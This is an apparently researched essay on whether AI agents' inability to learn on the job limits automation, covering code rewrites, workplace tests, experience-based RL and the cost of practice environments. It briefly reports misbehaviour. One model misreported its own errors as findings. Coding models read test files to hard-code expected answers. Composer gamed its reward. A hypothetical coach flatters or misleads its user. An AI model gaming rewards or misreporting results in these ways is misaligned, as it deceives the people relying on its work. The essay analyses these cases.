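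METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the claim that AI's lack of on-the-job learning is causing a long delay, at least in AI research. It has little bearing on whether AI can take over whole jobs, because Anthropic's staff still supply the knowledge they have gained by working there.

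### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the port.

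A human newcomer would need a long time just to read that much code. At roughly ten tokens a line, it is over five million tokens, several times what fits in a million-token context window. No agent could have had the whole program in context at once, so Sumner had to divide up the work. The programmer Simon Willison describes a sophisticated process with trial runs and adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in finished work.

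But a port requires unusually little knowledge that isn't written down. The old program specifies what the new one should do, down to its odd behaviour in rare cases. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could check the new version. An agent new to the codebase could discover its misunderstandings by running them, without waiting for a colleague to notice. Sumner, who supervised the agents, had written Bun's first line of Zig in April 2021, so he could draw on five years' experience of the codebase when the code and tests didn't settle a question.

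GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer, about 14.5 weeks, and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub replaced the old TypeScript version a piece at a time while continuing to ship releases. The work went through automated tests and human review, and was submitted in 128 pull requests (batches of changes sent for approval), an average of over 6,000 lines of the finished program per batch.

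*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) includes GitHub's migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust among several recent rewrites that AI has made worthwhile. One engineer led most of the migration, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) questions headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The engineer had a team's support, and the token bill excludes wages. Still, GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

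Both projects support Amodei's argument about codebases, at least for work where the code and tests contain nearly everything that matters. Existing code is less help in deciding what a program should do next. In GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026), an engineer who had used agents to change 345 files in under three days wrote that agents do very well on well-scoped problems but need "handholding" on problems a firm would give its senior engineers. The engineer advises planning with the agent before it changes anything and over-explaining one's assumptions, most of which a colleague of several years would already know.

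### Six models try Epoch AI's jobs

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

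Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the standard for employees either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Someone still has to find and fix the problems in work that meets 82% of the requirements. But few new employees would meet every requirement on their first attempt without help. A manager would correct them and expect better work next time. Because the models had only one attempt, the test measures how good they are on the first day but doesn't measure how good they would be after six months.

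The kinds of mistake give some indication. The table sorts examples from the two autumn rounds and from Epoch AI's article *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three of his own tasks. The last two columns are judgements.

| What went wrong | When | Main cause | Would time in the job help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude didn't know how Ho likes his articles written | February | Lack of context | Yes, if it kept his corrections |
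| ChatGPT made up the footnotes when copying an article | February | Weak execution | Not much |
| Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite many examples of Epoch AI's style | October | Poor judgement | Perhaps, with feedback |
| GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of test runs returned no answer | October | Weak execution | Yes, once somebody noticed |
| It then reported those failures as a finding about the models | October | Poor judgement | Only if somebody pointed it out |
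| Models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work | November | Poor judgement | Not by itself |

Lack of context causes fewer of these failures than Patel's account suggests. The model that drew the cluttered chart had the examples it needed but didn't see what they had in common. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. He still thought missing context about his preferences was a larger obstacle than the quality of the prose, and he expected better continual learning to help.

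Poor judgement also makes learning harder. A model that rates its own chart above a designer's better one will draw the wrong lesson from comparing them, and a model that mistakes its own error for a discovery will record it as one in its notes. This is the weakness in self-verification that Greenblatt described. If Epoch AI had let the models keep notes for six months, they might have picked up some bad habits as well as good ones.

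New models have improved without any on-the-job experience. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had a month earlier, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong, Burnham and Bye write in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect people to hand over more tasks as AI reaches the required quality, which would make AI's economic effects grow in steps.

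### Freelance work and busy reviewers

Freelancers often have no history with a client, so their work is a useful comparison. The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI systems on real freelance projects, such as animating products in 3D, transcribing music and coding web games. The Washington Post (2026) reported in January that the best system successfully completed 2.5% of the projects.

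That result describes models from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, but it still helps show why they fail. Lack of experience with the client can't explain most of the failures, because a human freelancer would often have lacked it too. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article attributes 45.6% of the failures to work below professional standard and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. Those are mostly failures of execution, which supports Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses limit AI before its inability to learn does. A professional's years of general practice may be part of what the models lacked, but developers can try to supply that in training.

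In software firms, the delay often comes after the AI has finished. Dubach, a blogger who has collected figures on AI coding, reports that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but spent 91% more time reviewing them. Measures of how well they delivered software did not change. He estimates that writing code is 25–35% of the work of developing software. If coding is 30% of the work and AI makes it twice as fast, the total falls by only 15%, even if nothing else slows down. An agent that had learned a project's standards might need less checking, so some of the reviewing may be needed because agents don't learn on the job, though firms also review the work of people who have been there for years.

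This makes firms' own explanations for limiting AI hard to interpret. When a manager says in a survey that AI is unreliable, the agent may be making random errors, or it may be repeating the same error every week because nobody can teach it. Only the second problem is a failure to learn, and the manager may not know which one the agent has.

### Agents that stay in one place

The longest detailed record of an agent working in one codebase comes from Microsoft. In 2025, its developers began using Copilot's coding agent on the core of .NET, a platform for building software. The core has millions of lines of code. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent submitted 878 pull requests over ten months, and the team merged 535. The summary gives a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably excludes pull requests that were still open.

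The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote a text file with proper set-up instructions for it. As with the whiteboards at the car plant, people, not the agent, had to notice what was going wrong and work out the lessons. Some of the rise may also have come from newer models, or from developers learning which tasks to give the agent. To separate these causes, Microsoft would need to run the latest model on the same tasks without the instructions.

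The agent succeeded most often at cleaning up and removing code (84.7%) and least often at making code faster (54.5%). It also struggled with judgements about the program's architecture. After ten months, human review had become the bottleneck here too.

Some people now run AI agents continuously. Such an agent could in principle get to know its user better every month by adding to its notes. The blogger Pawel Jozefiak built one that works while he sleeps, and he has called it self-improving. But in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026), he names three moments in twelve months when an AI model amazed him, and all three came with new models: Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

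This is one person's impression, and people notice a sudden jump more easily than a slow improvement. But he liked how well Fable 5 pulled the right information out of a large context. A better model may so make an agent's old notes more valuable, much as the newer models at *Earthborne Rangers* got more from practice. If so, the improvement an employer sees after a release comes partly from experience that the previous model had stored but couldn't use well.

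### The tasks that firms keep for people

The developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably understated AI's value. Firms, by contrast, tend to give agents the work that agents do well and leave the rest to staff, so the agents' success rates overstate how much of a job AI could do.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month and gives an agent the 300 with the clearest instructions, of which it completes 90%. If it would complete only 20% of the other 700, its success rate on all the firm's work would be 41%, but the firm's records would include only the 90%. Any tasks that depend on long familiarity with the firm are probably among the 700, and the agent's results on the 300 are almost no guide to how it would do on them.

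Firms also take on different work when AI makes some kinds easier. According to Engineer's Codex, programmers long considered it a classic mistake to rewrite a working program from scratch, because it took up engineers' time and added little for customers. Agents are good at rewrites, so companies now do more of them. Some of METR's developers also said they attempted different tasks once they had agents. The amount of work AI does can therefore grow quickly even if AI makes little progress on the tasks that people learn by doing. To measure that progress, a firm would have to assign some tasks to agents at random, including ones it would normally never give them, and continue long enough for experience to make a difference.

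## Agents that learn mainly from their own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, and much less from what people have written. A firm that gave its agents unfamiliar tasks for months, for example, would have a long record of what they tried and how it turned out. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, is best known for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

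They think a model can become competent at many things by imitating human data, but they doubt that imitation alone can take it far beyond human ability. Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't include discoveries that people haven't made yet, such as new proofs. A fixed method of generating synthetic data stops helping once the model becomes too strong to learn from it. An agent's own attempts keep producing new data as the agent improves.

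Silver and Sutton define learning from experience broadly. In a footnote, they count adaptation in context as well as changes to a model's weights, so by their definition GPT-6 Astra learned from experience when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. The experience can also include people. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, some of which is experience of humans.

### Four differences from a chat model

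A chat model carries little or nothing from one conversation into the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to have a single stream of experience that lasts for years, as people do. Such an agent could accept a worse result today for a better one later. For example, a language tutor might assign a student a dull week of verb endings to improve the result of the spring exam. Notes files have since given chat products some of this continuity, but a file of preferences doesn't give a model the goal of improving the exam result.

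The proposed agents would also act in the world and observe the results. A chat model mostly exchanges text with a person, whereas these agents would run code, operate ordinary software, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. This part of the proposal has probably progressed furthest, since coding agents now routinely run the programs they write.

The largest change is to the rewards. Developers often train chat models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. For example, a rater reads two cake recipes and picks the one that looks better, and training pushes the model towards it. If the rater wrongly thinks an idea is bad, the model learns to avoid it, so the rater's judgement limits how good the model can become. For a "grounded" reward, someone would have to bake the cake and report whether it tasted good. That reward also comes from a person, but it is based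 on a result.

Finally, the agents would plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Chat models reason largely in human language and inherit human assumptions. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in theistic terms. People got past such ideas by making predictions and running experiments. An agent could do the same with a world model, which predicts the result of each action and corrects itself when it is wrong.

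### A health coach with an adjustable reward

An agent that maximised a single measurement, such as the number of steps its user takes, would make a poor health coach. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that the user can adjust, which a neural network would calculate from the coach's interactions with her and the readings from her watch. If she asked to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. The coach would learn to increase the reward, and her occasional feedback would change how the network calculates it.

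Suppose the network starts with this formula, which leaves out heart rate for simplicity:

$$\text{reward} = 1 \times \text{extra steps (thousands)} + 2 \times \text{extra hours of sleep}$$

A late-evening run adds 5,000 steps but takes away an hour of sleep, for a reward of 5 − 2 = 3. A lunchtime walk adds 2,000 steps and takes away no sleep, for a reward of 2, so the coach recommends the run. Two weeks later the user complains that she is exhausted, and the network raises the weight on sleep from 2 to 4. The reward for the run falls to 5 − 4 = 1 while the reward for the walk stays at 2, so the coach switches to the walk, even though the user didn't mention the run or the walk.

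Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human data could support a lot of learning without human help, as in this example, where she supplied one complaint and the rest of the data came from her watch. But her complaint doesn't show which part of the formula was wrong. She may be exhausted because of a new baby, in which case the run was fine. To interpret the complaint correctly, the network would need a good model of people, which would probably have to come from human data or from many other users. Silver and Sutton sketch the design as one possible approach and report no experiment with it.

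### From AlphaProof to slower work

Their main evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned. The system proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved. The system loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher.

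AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than existed in Lean. The researchers used a language model to translate about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever statement came out. Its main round of practice used about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days.

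At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, though each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

Before it began learning from its own practice, AlphaProof trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and imitated some 300,000 steps from human proofs. It is good evidence that experience can take a system well beyond what it has learned from people, but it isn't evidence that a system can do without human knowledge.

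AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, is a purer example of learning from experience because it discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton concede that systems like it never moved from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems with seemingly ill-defined rewards. They expect agents to do so now by combining reinforcement learning with the general abilities of language models.

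The health coach would get far less data from one user than AlphaProof had to learn from. One user provides about 180 nights of sleep data in six months, and it would take about 220,000 users a year to provide as many nights as AlphaProof had problems, 80 million. A large company could find that many users, but the coach would then learn mostly what suits them in general, as Cursor's Composer does, and less about any one user.

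Outcomes at work are also noisy. Suppose the accounts clerk wants to know whether to phone late payers or email them, and that 60% pay within a week of an email and 70% within a week of a call. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to try each method on about 355 customers. If 30 customers a month pay late, this would take her about two years, whereas Lean can check a step of a proof almost immediately.

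No learning algorithm can avoid this problem if it uses only the payment records. The clerk avoids it by asking a customer why he hasn't paid or asking a colleague what usually works. An agent could do the same, and Silver and Sutton would count those conversations as experience, but the agent would then be relying on what people know. AlphaProof's success should carry over best to work that produces many quick and clear results, such as making software run faster.

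### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton has a more general reason for thinking that agents must keep learning, which he and Khurram Javed, another former student, call the big world hypothesis. In this view, the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can store the best response to every situation, so an agent should instead keep adjusting an approximation to suit its present circumstances.

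An agent can need to keep learning even if nothing new ever happens, because it may be too small to store the whole pattern. Suppose an ice-cream shop sells 140 tubs a day in summer and 60 in winter, and its forecasting program can store only one number. The best fixed number is 100, which is wrong by 40 every day. If the program instead replaces the number each evening with that day's sales, its forecast will be wrong only when the season changes. A program with room for both numbers and a calendar could stop learning.

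The argument therefore depends on how large the model is relative to what the job requires it to know. Frontier models may well be large enough to store most of the general knowledge that a clerk uses. But a model of any size would still lack an invoicing rule that the hospital introduced after training ended. It would have to get the rule later, though it could do so by reading a notes file. The big world hypothesis supports some kind of updating but doesn't settle whether the weights have to change.

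In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea by treating the agent as a program running inside its environment, which is therefore always larger than the agent. In their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. However, they score agents on "interactivity", the ability to keep adapting by learning new predictions, and their experiment measures this against a copy of the agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The result makes the hypothesis precise, but an employer who wants invoices paid may be happy with a suboptimal agent.

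Sutton and Javed go further and consider synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They also think the world is far more complex than any simulator. If so, practice in simulated offices will always leave something out. This seems right, but it doesn't show how much the omissions would matter in a given job.

### When a network loses the ability to learn

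An agent that learns for years needs a network that remains able to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks gradually lose this ability. Loss of plasticity makes a network worse at acquiring new skills, and is distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old ones.

In the simplest experiment, each network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 pictures and took a test on 200 others, then moved on to another pair, such as stop signs and school buses. Later pairs were no harder, so falling test scores would mean the network was learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

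In another experiment, a network learned five new classes of image at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning was helping. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. The network kept training on the old classes, which largely rules out forgetting as the cause of the decline.

In the worst failure, a simulated robot ant was learning to walk with a standard RL method that developers have also used on language models. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse. By 20 million steps it was failing every time, although its environment had not changed.

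Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near-copies of each other. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one procedure to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every so often, the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't disturb the rest of the network. Reset units start with a score of zero, so they are exempt from further resets for a while. In the experiment with 100 classes,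 the algorithm reset only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

Continual backpropagation performed best on the pairs of pictures and eliminated the loss of learning ability in the experiment with 100 classes. It kept the ant improving for the full 50 million steps when combined with a standard technique that pulls all weights slightly towards zero. On the picture pairs, that technique alone maintained learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

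Dohare and colleagues didn't test language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. In a test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though even the largest lost some. Microsoft AI's reasoning model kept improving through thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so plasticity loss may be mild in large models over training of that length. It could be more serious over years of updates at one workplace.

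Sutton has also called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital. These experiments don't support that claim, since they measured new learning rather than retention of old learning. The running score could cause forgetting, because it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. If an agent does the firm's tax return once a year, the units it uses for the return may look idle for the other eleven months, and the algorithm could then reset them.

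### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab in July 2026. They want to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton thinks present deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas.

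The lab takes its name from a design that Sutton had been presenting in talks, including one described in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Every part of the agent would learn continually, and the agent would set its own subtasks. An agent doing a clerk's work, for example, might notice that customers who reply to a reminder usually pay, and set itself the subtask of getting a reply. It would then learn ways of getting one, learn to predict what each leads to, and use the predictions to plan.

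The lab's first research post deals with a smaller problem. When a network makes an error, the usual training methods adjust all the weights involved, even those attached to irrelevant inputs, so the network partly learns noise. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton and Javed compared this with IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's, and a new version for neural networks. Both learn which inputs are predictive and mainly adjust the weights for those. In the lab's tests, the new version found the real pattern when noise prevented standard training from doing so. It also learned from data as it arrived, without storing or replaying it. This is progress on one component, but an agent that could hold a job is still a long way off.

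Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has much more money and has published less about its methods. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) reports a $5.1 billion valuation for the London company and says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The company then had no product or public roadmap. Its announcements since have mostly been about computing and staff. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that its September recruits include Junhyuk Oh, who had used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

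Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the superlearner will use no pretraining. This plan is bolder than the one in the 2025 paper, and AlphaProof is weak evidence for it because AlphaProof was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. AlphaZero is stronger evidence, but it had the exact rules of Go to practise with. A superlearner without pretraining would also have to learn English before it could do tasks such as reading an invoice.

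### Gamed rewards and risky experiments

An agent that learns from a reward may game it, as Composer did. The health coach could learn that flattering its user improves her feedback more easily than making her fitter does. Silver and Sutton answer that a reward users can adjust is safer than a fixed one. People similarly set goals for each other and change them when they notice someone gaming the system. Silver and Sutton accept that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Adjusting the reward works for problems the user notices quickly, such as exhaustion, but it would do little about a knee injury that develops over a year, or about a coach that has become good at persuading her that all is well.

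Exploration is also risky. To find strategies that people have overlooked, an agent has to try things that people think are bad ideas, and people are usually right. AlphaZero could lose millions of games and use up nothing but computing time, but a firm won't let an agent insult a tenth of its customers to see how they react. A world model would help, because the agent could predict a plan's effects and reject the plan without trying it. But the coach would have to learn its world model from the same few hundred nights of data, whereas the rules of Go determine exactly where each move leads. The model would also be least accurate about untried actions, which are the ones the agent needs to explore.

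Silver and Sutton see some benefit in this slowness. They suggest that physical experience may act as a natural brake on AI improving itself, because a new drug still needs long trials, however clever its designer. On-the-job learning would be slowed in the same way. Even if continual learning were solved, agents might still need months to learn jobs in which results take months to arrive.

### Learning before release and after it

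Another objection is that language models already learn from experience, through reinforcement learning before release. Silver and Sutton agree, and cite DeepSeek's reasoning model as a sign that the transition had begun. They add that most such training has used short episodes, which don't prepare an agent for a stream of experience lasting years.

The table separates systems by when they learn from their own attempts.

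| System | When it learns | What happens to the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof in its main training | Before release | It stays in the weights |
| AlphaProof on a very hard problem | During use | It helps with that problem only |
| Cursor's Composer | After release | It goes into new weights that all users share |
| An agent with a frozen model and notes | After release | It stays in the notes |
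| Oak Lab's planned agent | All the time | It goes into the agent's own weights |

AlphaProof does some of its learning while in use. When it faces a very hard problem, it generates variations of the problem and trains on them. Hubert and colleagues report that this training, with up to 500 chip-days per problem, raised the share of past Olympiad problems it solved from 43.7% to 58.3%. But the training always starts from the same released agent, so what AlphaProof learns from one hard problem doesn't help with the next.

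Most of the evidence in the 2025 paper thus concerns learning before release, and Patel's critics can use it as easily as his supporters can. Neither AlphaProof nor AlphaZero had to learn anything that could be learned only from the results of work at one particular workplace.

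## Building practice environments for every occupation

AlphaProof did nearly all of its lasting learning before release, on problems its developers had prepared. AI companies now take a similar approach to office work, building RL environments, which are simulated tasks with a scoring rule, and having a model practise in them before any customer uses it. If they could do this for every occupation, a frozen model might start each job already competent, and its inability to learn on the job would matter much less.

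### A simulated office for the accounts clerk

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. The environment consists of the actions a model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files and software. A task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. To train a clerk, a developer could start from O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a page in the main US database of occupations, which lists 28 duties. One of them is to match order forms with invoices. Turning that duty into practice takes five steps:

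1. Programmers build copies of an accounting program, an inbox and a shared folder, and fill them with the records of an invented firm.
2. Someone who knows the work writes a task: "Match this month's 40 supplier invoices with our orders and put a hold on any that are wrong." She plants three errors, namely a bill for 12 boxes when the firm ordered 10, a price that is too high, and a bill the firm has already paid.
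3. She or a programmer writes the grader, which reads the accounting records afterwards and gives a score of 1 if the holds are right and 0 if they aren't.
4. The training software starts 64 identical copies of the office, and the model attempts the task in each. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ. Say 16 of them succeed.
5. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The software changes the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

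The last step does nothing if all 64 attempts get the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer may drop it and move on to harder ones. Hundreds of tasks can use the same simulated office, so the developer doesn't have to rebuild the software for each.

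The copies are necessary because a real firm can't return to the same starting point 64 times. Patel calls work that a model can repeat this way "grindable", and thinks computer use improved more slowly than programming partly because it is less grindable. Checking whether an agent has bought the right item on Amazon is easy, but Amazon won't let a thousand agents try the same checkout. Good copies are also hard to make. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers use AI to hastily build buggy websites that are useless for training.

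### What a flawed grader teaches

Suppose the grader checks only whether the three bad invoices are on hold. A careful attempt that catches two of them scores 0, while an attempt that puts all 40 invoices on hold scores 1. Training uses only the scores, so it makes the second approach more likely. After enough practice, the model will hold every invoice, and a firm using it would stop paying its suppliers.

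The builders can fix this by failing any attempt that holds a good invoice. But then the model may find another shortcut, such as opening a folder where someone left the answers. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Sholto Douglas, who was working on RL at Anthropic, told Patel that programming models had searched stored files to find out what a test checked, then written code containing just the expected values. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

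Other duties are hard to grade. A clerk has to write to a late-paying customer firmly enough to get the money but politely enough to keep the business. Another model could score the email's tone against a checklist, but how realistically the simulated customer reacts depends on how well its builders understand customers.

### The case for teaching jobs in advance

Mechanize, a start-up, aims to automate the whole economy by building environments of this kind. According to The Decoder, one of its founders described the work to The New York Times as "creating a very boring video game". In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), the founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, propose training a model in two stages. The model first imitates recordings of professionals doing the job, so that it will sometimes succeed when it tries the job. Then it practises in environments that reproduce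 more and more of what people do at work, including dealing with colleagues and vague instructions.

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare current RL to language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each use. GPT-3 was trained on so much varied text that it could do new tasks from a few examples. The founders predict that practice in thousands of varied environments will likewise produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work.

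Training models this way would take a huge number of practice tasks. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that if developers used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, they would need tasks that would take people about 10,000 years to complete. To get that many, they suggest having models rebuild existing programs from detailed descriptions and checking the results against the originals. They admit that few programmers do this day to day, and they doubt it would be enough to automate all labour.

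GPT-3's developers could also get varied text almost for free, and each word provided some feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. The analogy may still hold, but giving a model the same breadth of experience through RL would cost far more.

Bricken's forecast that companies will automate white-collar work within five years doesn't depend on models generalising. He and Douglas thought automation would be worthwhile even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", because the data would cost little compared with salaries. Bricken added that people also need more teaching than we tend to remember. For example, a first-time Photoshop user would probably look for a video of someone using it.

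All of these people had an interest in the outcome. *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's launch statement, which lists Douglas and Patel among its investors. Patel's doubts about environments therefore conflict with his financial interest.

### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued that this training makes little sense if human-like learners are close. Either models will soon learn on the job, which makes it pointless to teach them Excel and web browsing in advance, or they won't, and AGI isn't imminent. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He thinks robotics shows the problem most clearly. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. But because no AI system learns that well, companies have to collect data in a thousand homes on how to pick up dishes and fold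 laundry.

Building these environments is weaker evidence of what AI companies believe than Patel suggests. A company that expected human-like learners in three years would still need to serve customers until then. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion. At those prices, a company could buy environments as a hedge, regardless of when it expected human-like learners.

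Patel also rejects the reply that companies only need environments to create an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to make AI learn like a person. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. AlphaProof gives some reason to doubt this, because it doesn't learn like a child but solved an Olympiad problem that only five contestants could. Patel argues more convincingly that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides, so companies that pay for such training must expect it to be useful for something else.

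The most natural defence of advance training is that teaching a skill once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is particular to one company. The strength of his objection therefore depends on how much it costs to train models for the parts of a job that companies share, and for the parts they don't.

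### What it would cost to cover every occupation

A rough estimate of the shared part is:

$$\text{cost} = \text{duties} \times \text{practice tasks per duty} \times (\text{price of a task} + \text{computing per task})$$

O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 duties across all occupations, including physical ones that a simulated office couldn't teach. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per training task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), by the founders of Mechanize, estimates the cost of the computing used to train on each task. Assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at a retail price of $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and five runs cost $2,400. The actual cost is probably lower, since retail prices include a profit.

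Nobody knows how many practice tasks a model needs for each duty, so the table gives four possibilities.

| Practice tasks per duty | Total tasks | Cost if tasks sell for $200 | Cost if tasks sell for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 188,000 | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 100 | 1.9 million | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| 1,000 | 19 million | $49 billion | $83 billion |
| 10,000 | 188 million | $490 billion | $829 billion |

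The total depends mostly on the number of practice tasks. A tenfold difference in the price of a task changes the total by a factor of only 1.7, because computing costs $2,400 per task either way. The simulated software affects the total even less. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and $300,000 for a good copy of an application as complex as Slack. Even if every duty needed its own $300,000 copy, the copies would add less than $6 billion to the total.

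American workers earn about $18 trillion a year, and the environments in every row but the last would cost less than half a percent of that. Building 100 tasks for each of an accounts clerk's 28 duties would cost about $12 million at the higher price. According to O*NET, the US has 1.6 million such clerks, who earn a median of $24.36 an hour, so together they earn $12 million in under twenty minutes. On cost, then, Bricken and Douglas seem to be right about the shared part of office work.

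Time could be a bigger problem than money. If task builders cost $100 an hour, a $2,000 task takes 20 hours to build. At that rate, 1.9 million tasks would take about 19,000 years of full-time work. Ten thousand people could finish in about two years, but they would need nineteen years if models needed 1,000 tasks per duty. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing the experts and checking their work is already harder than finding them.

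### When every firm needs its own
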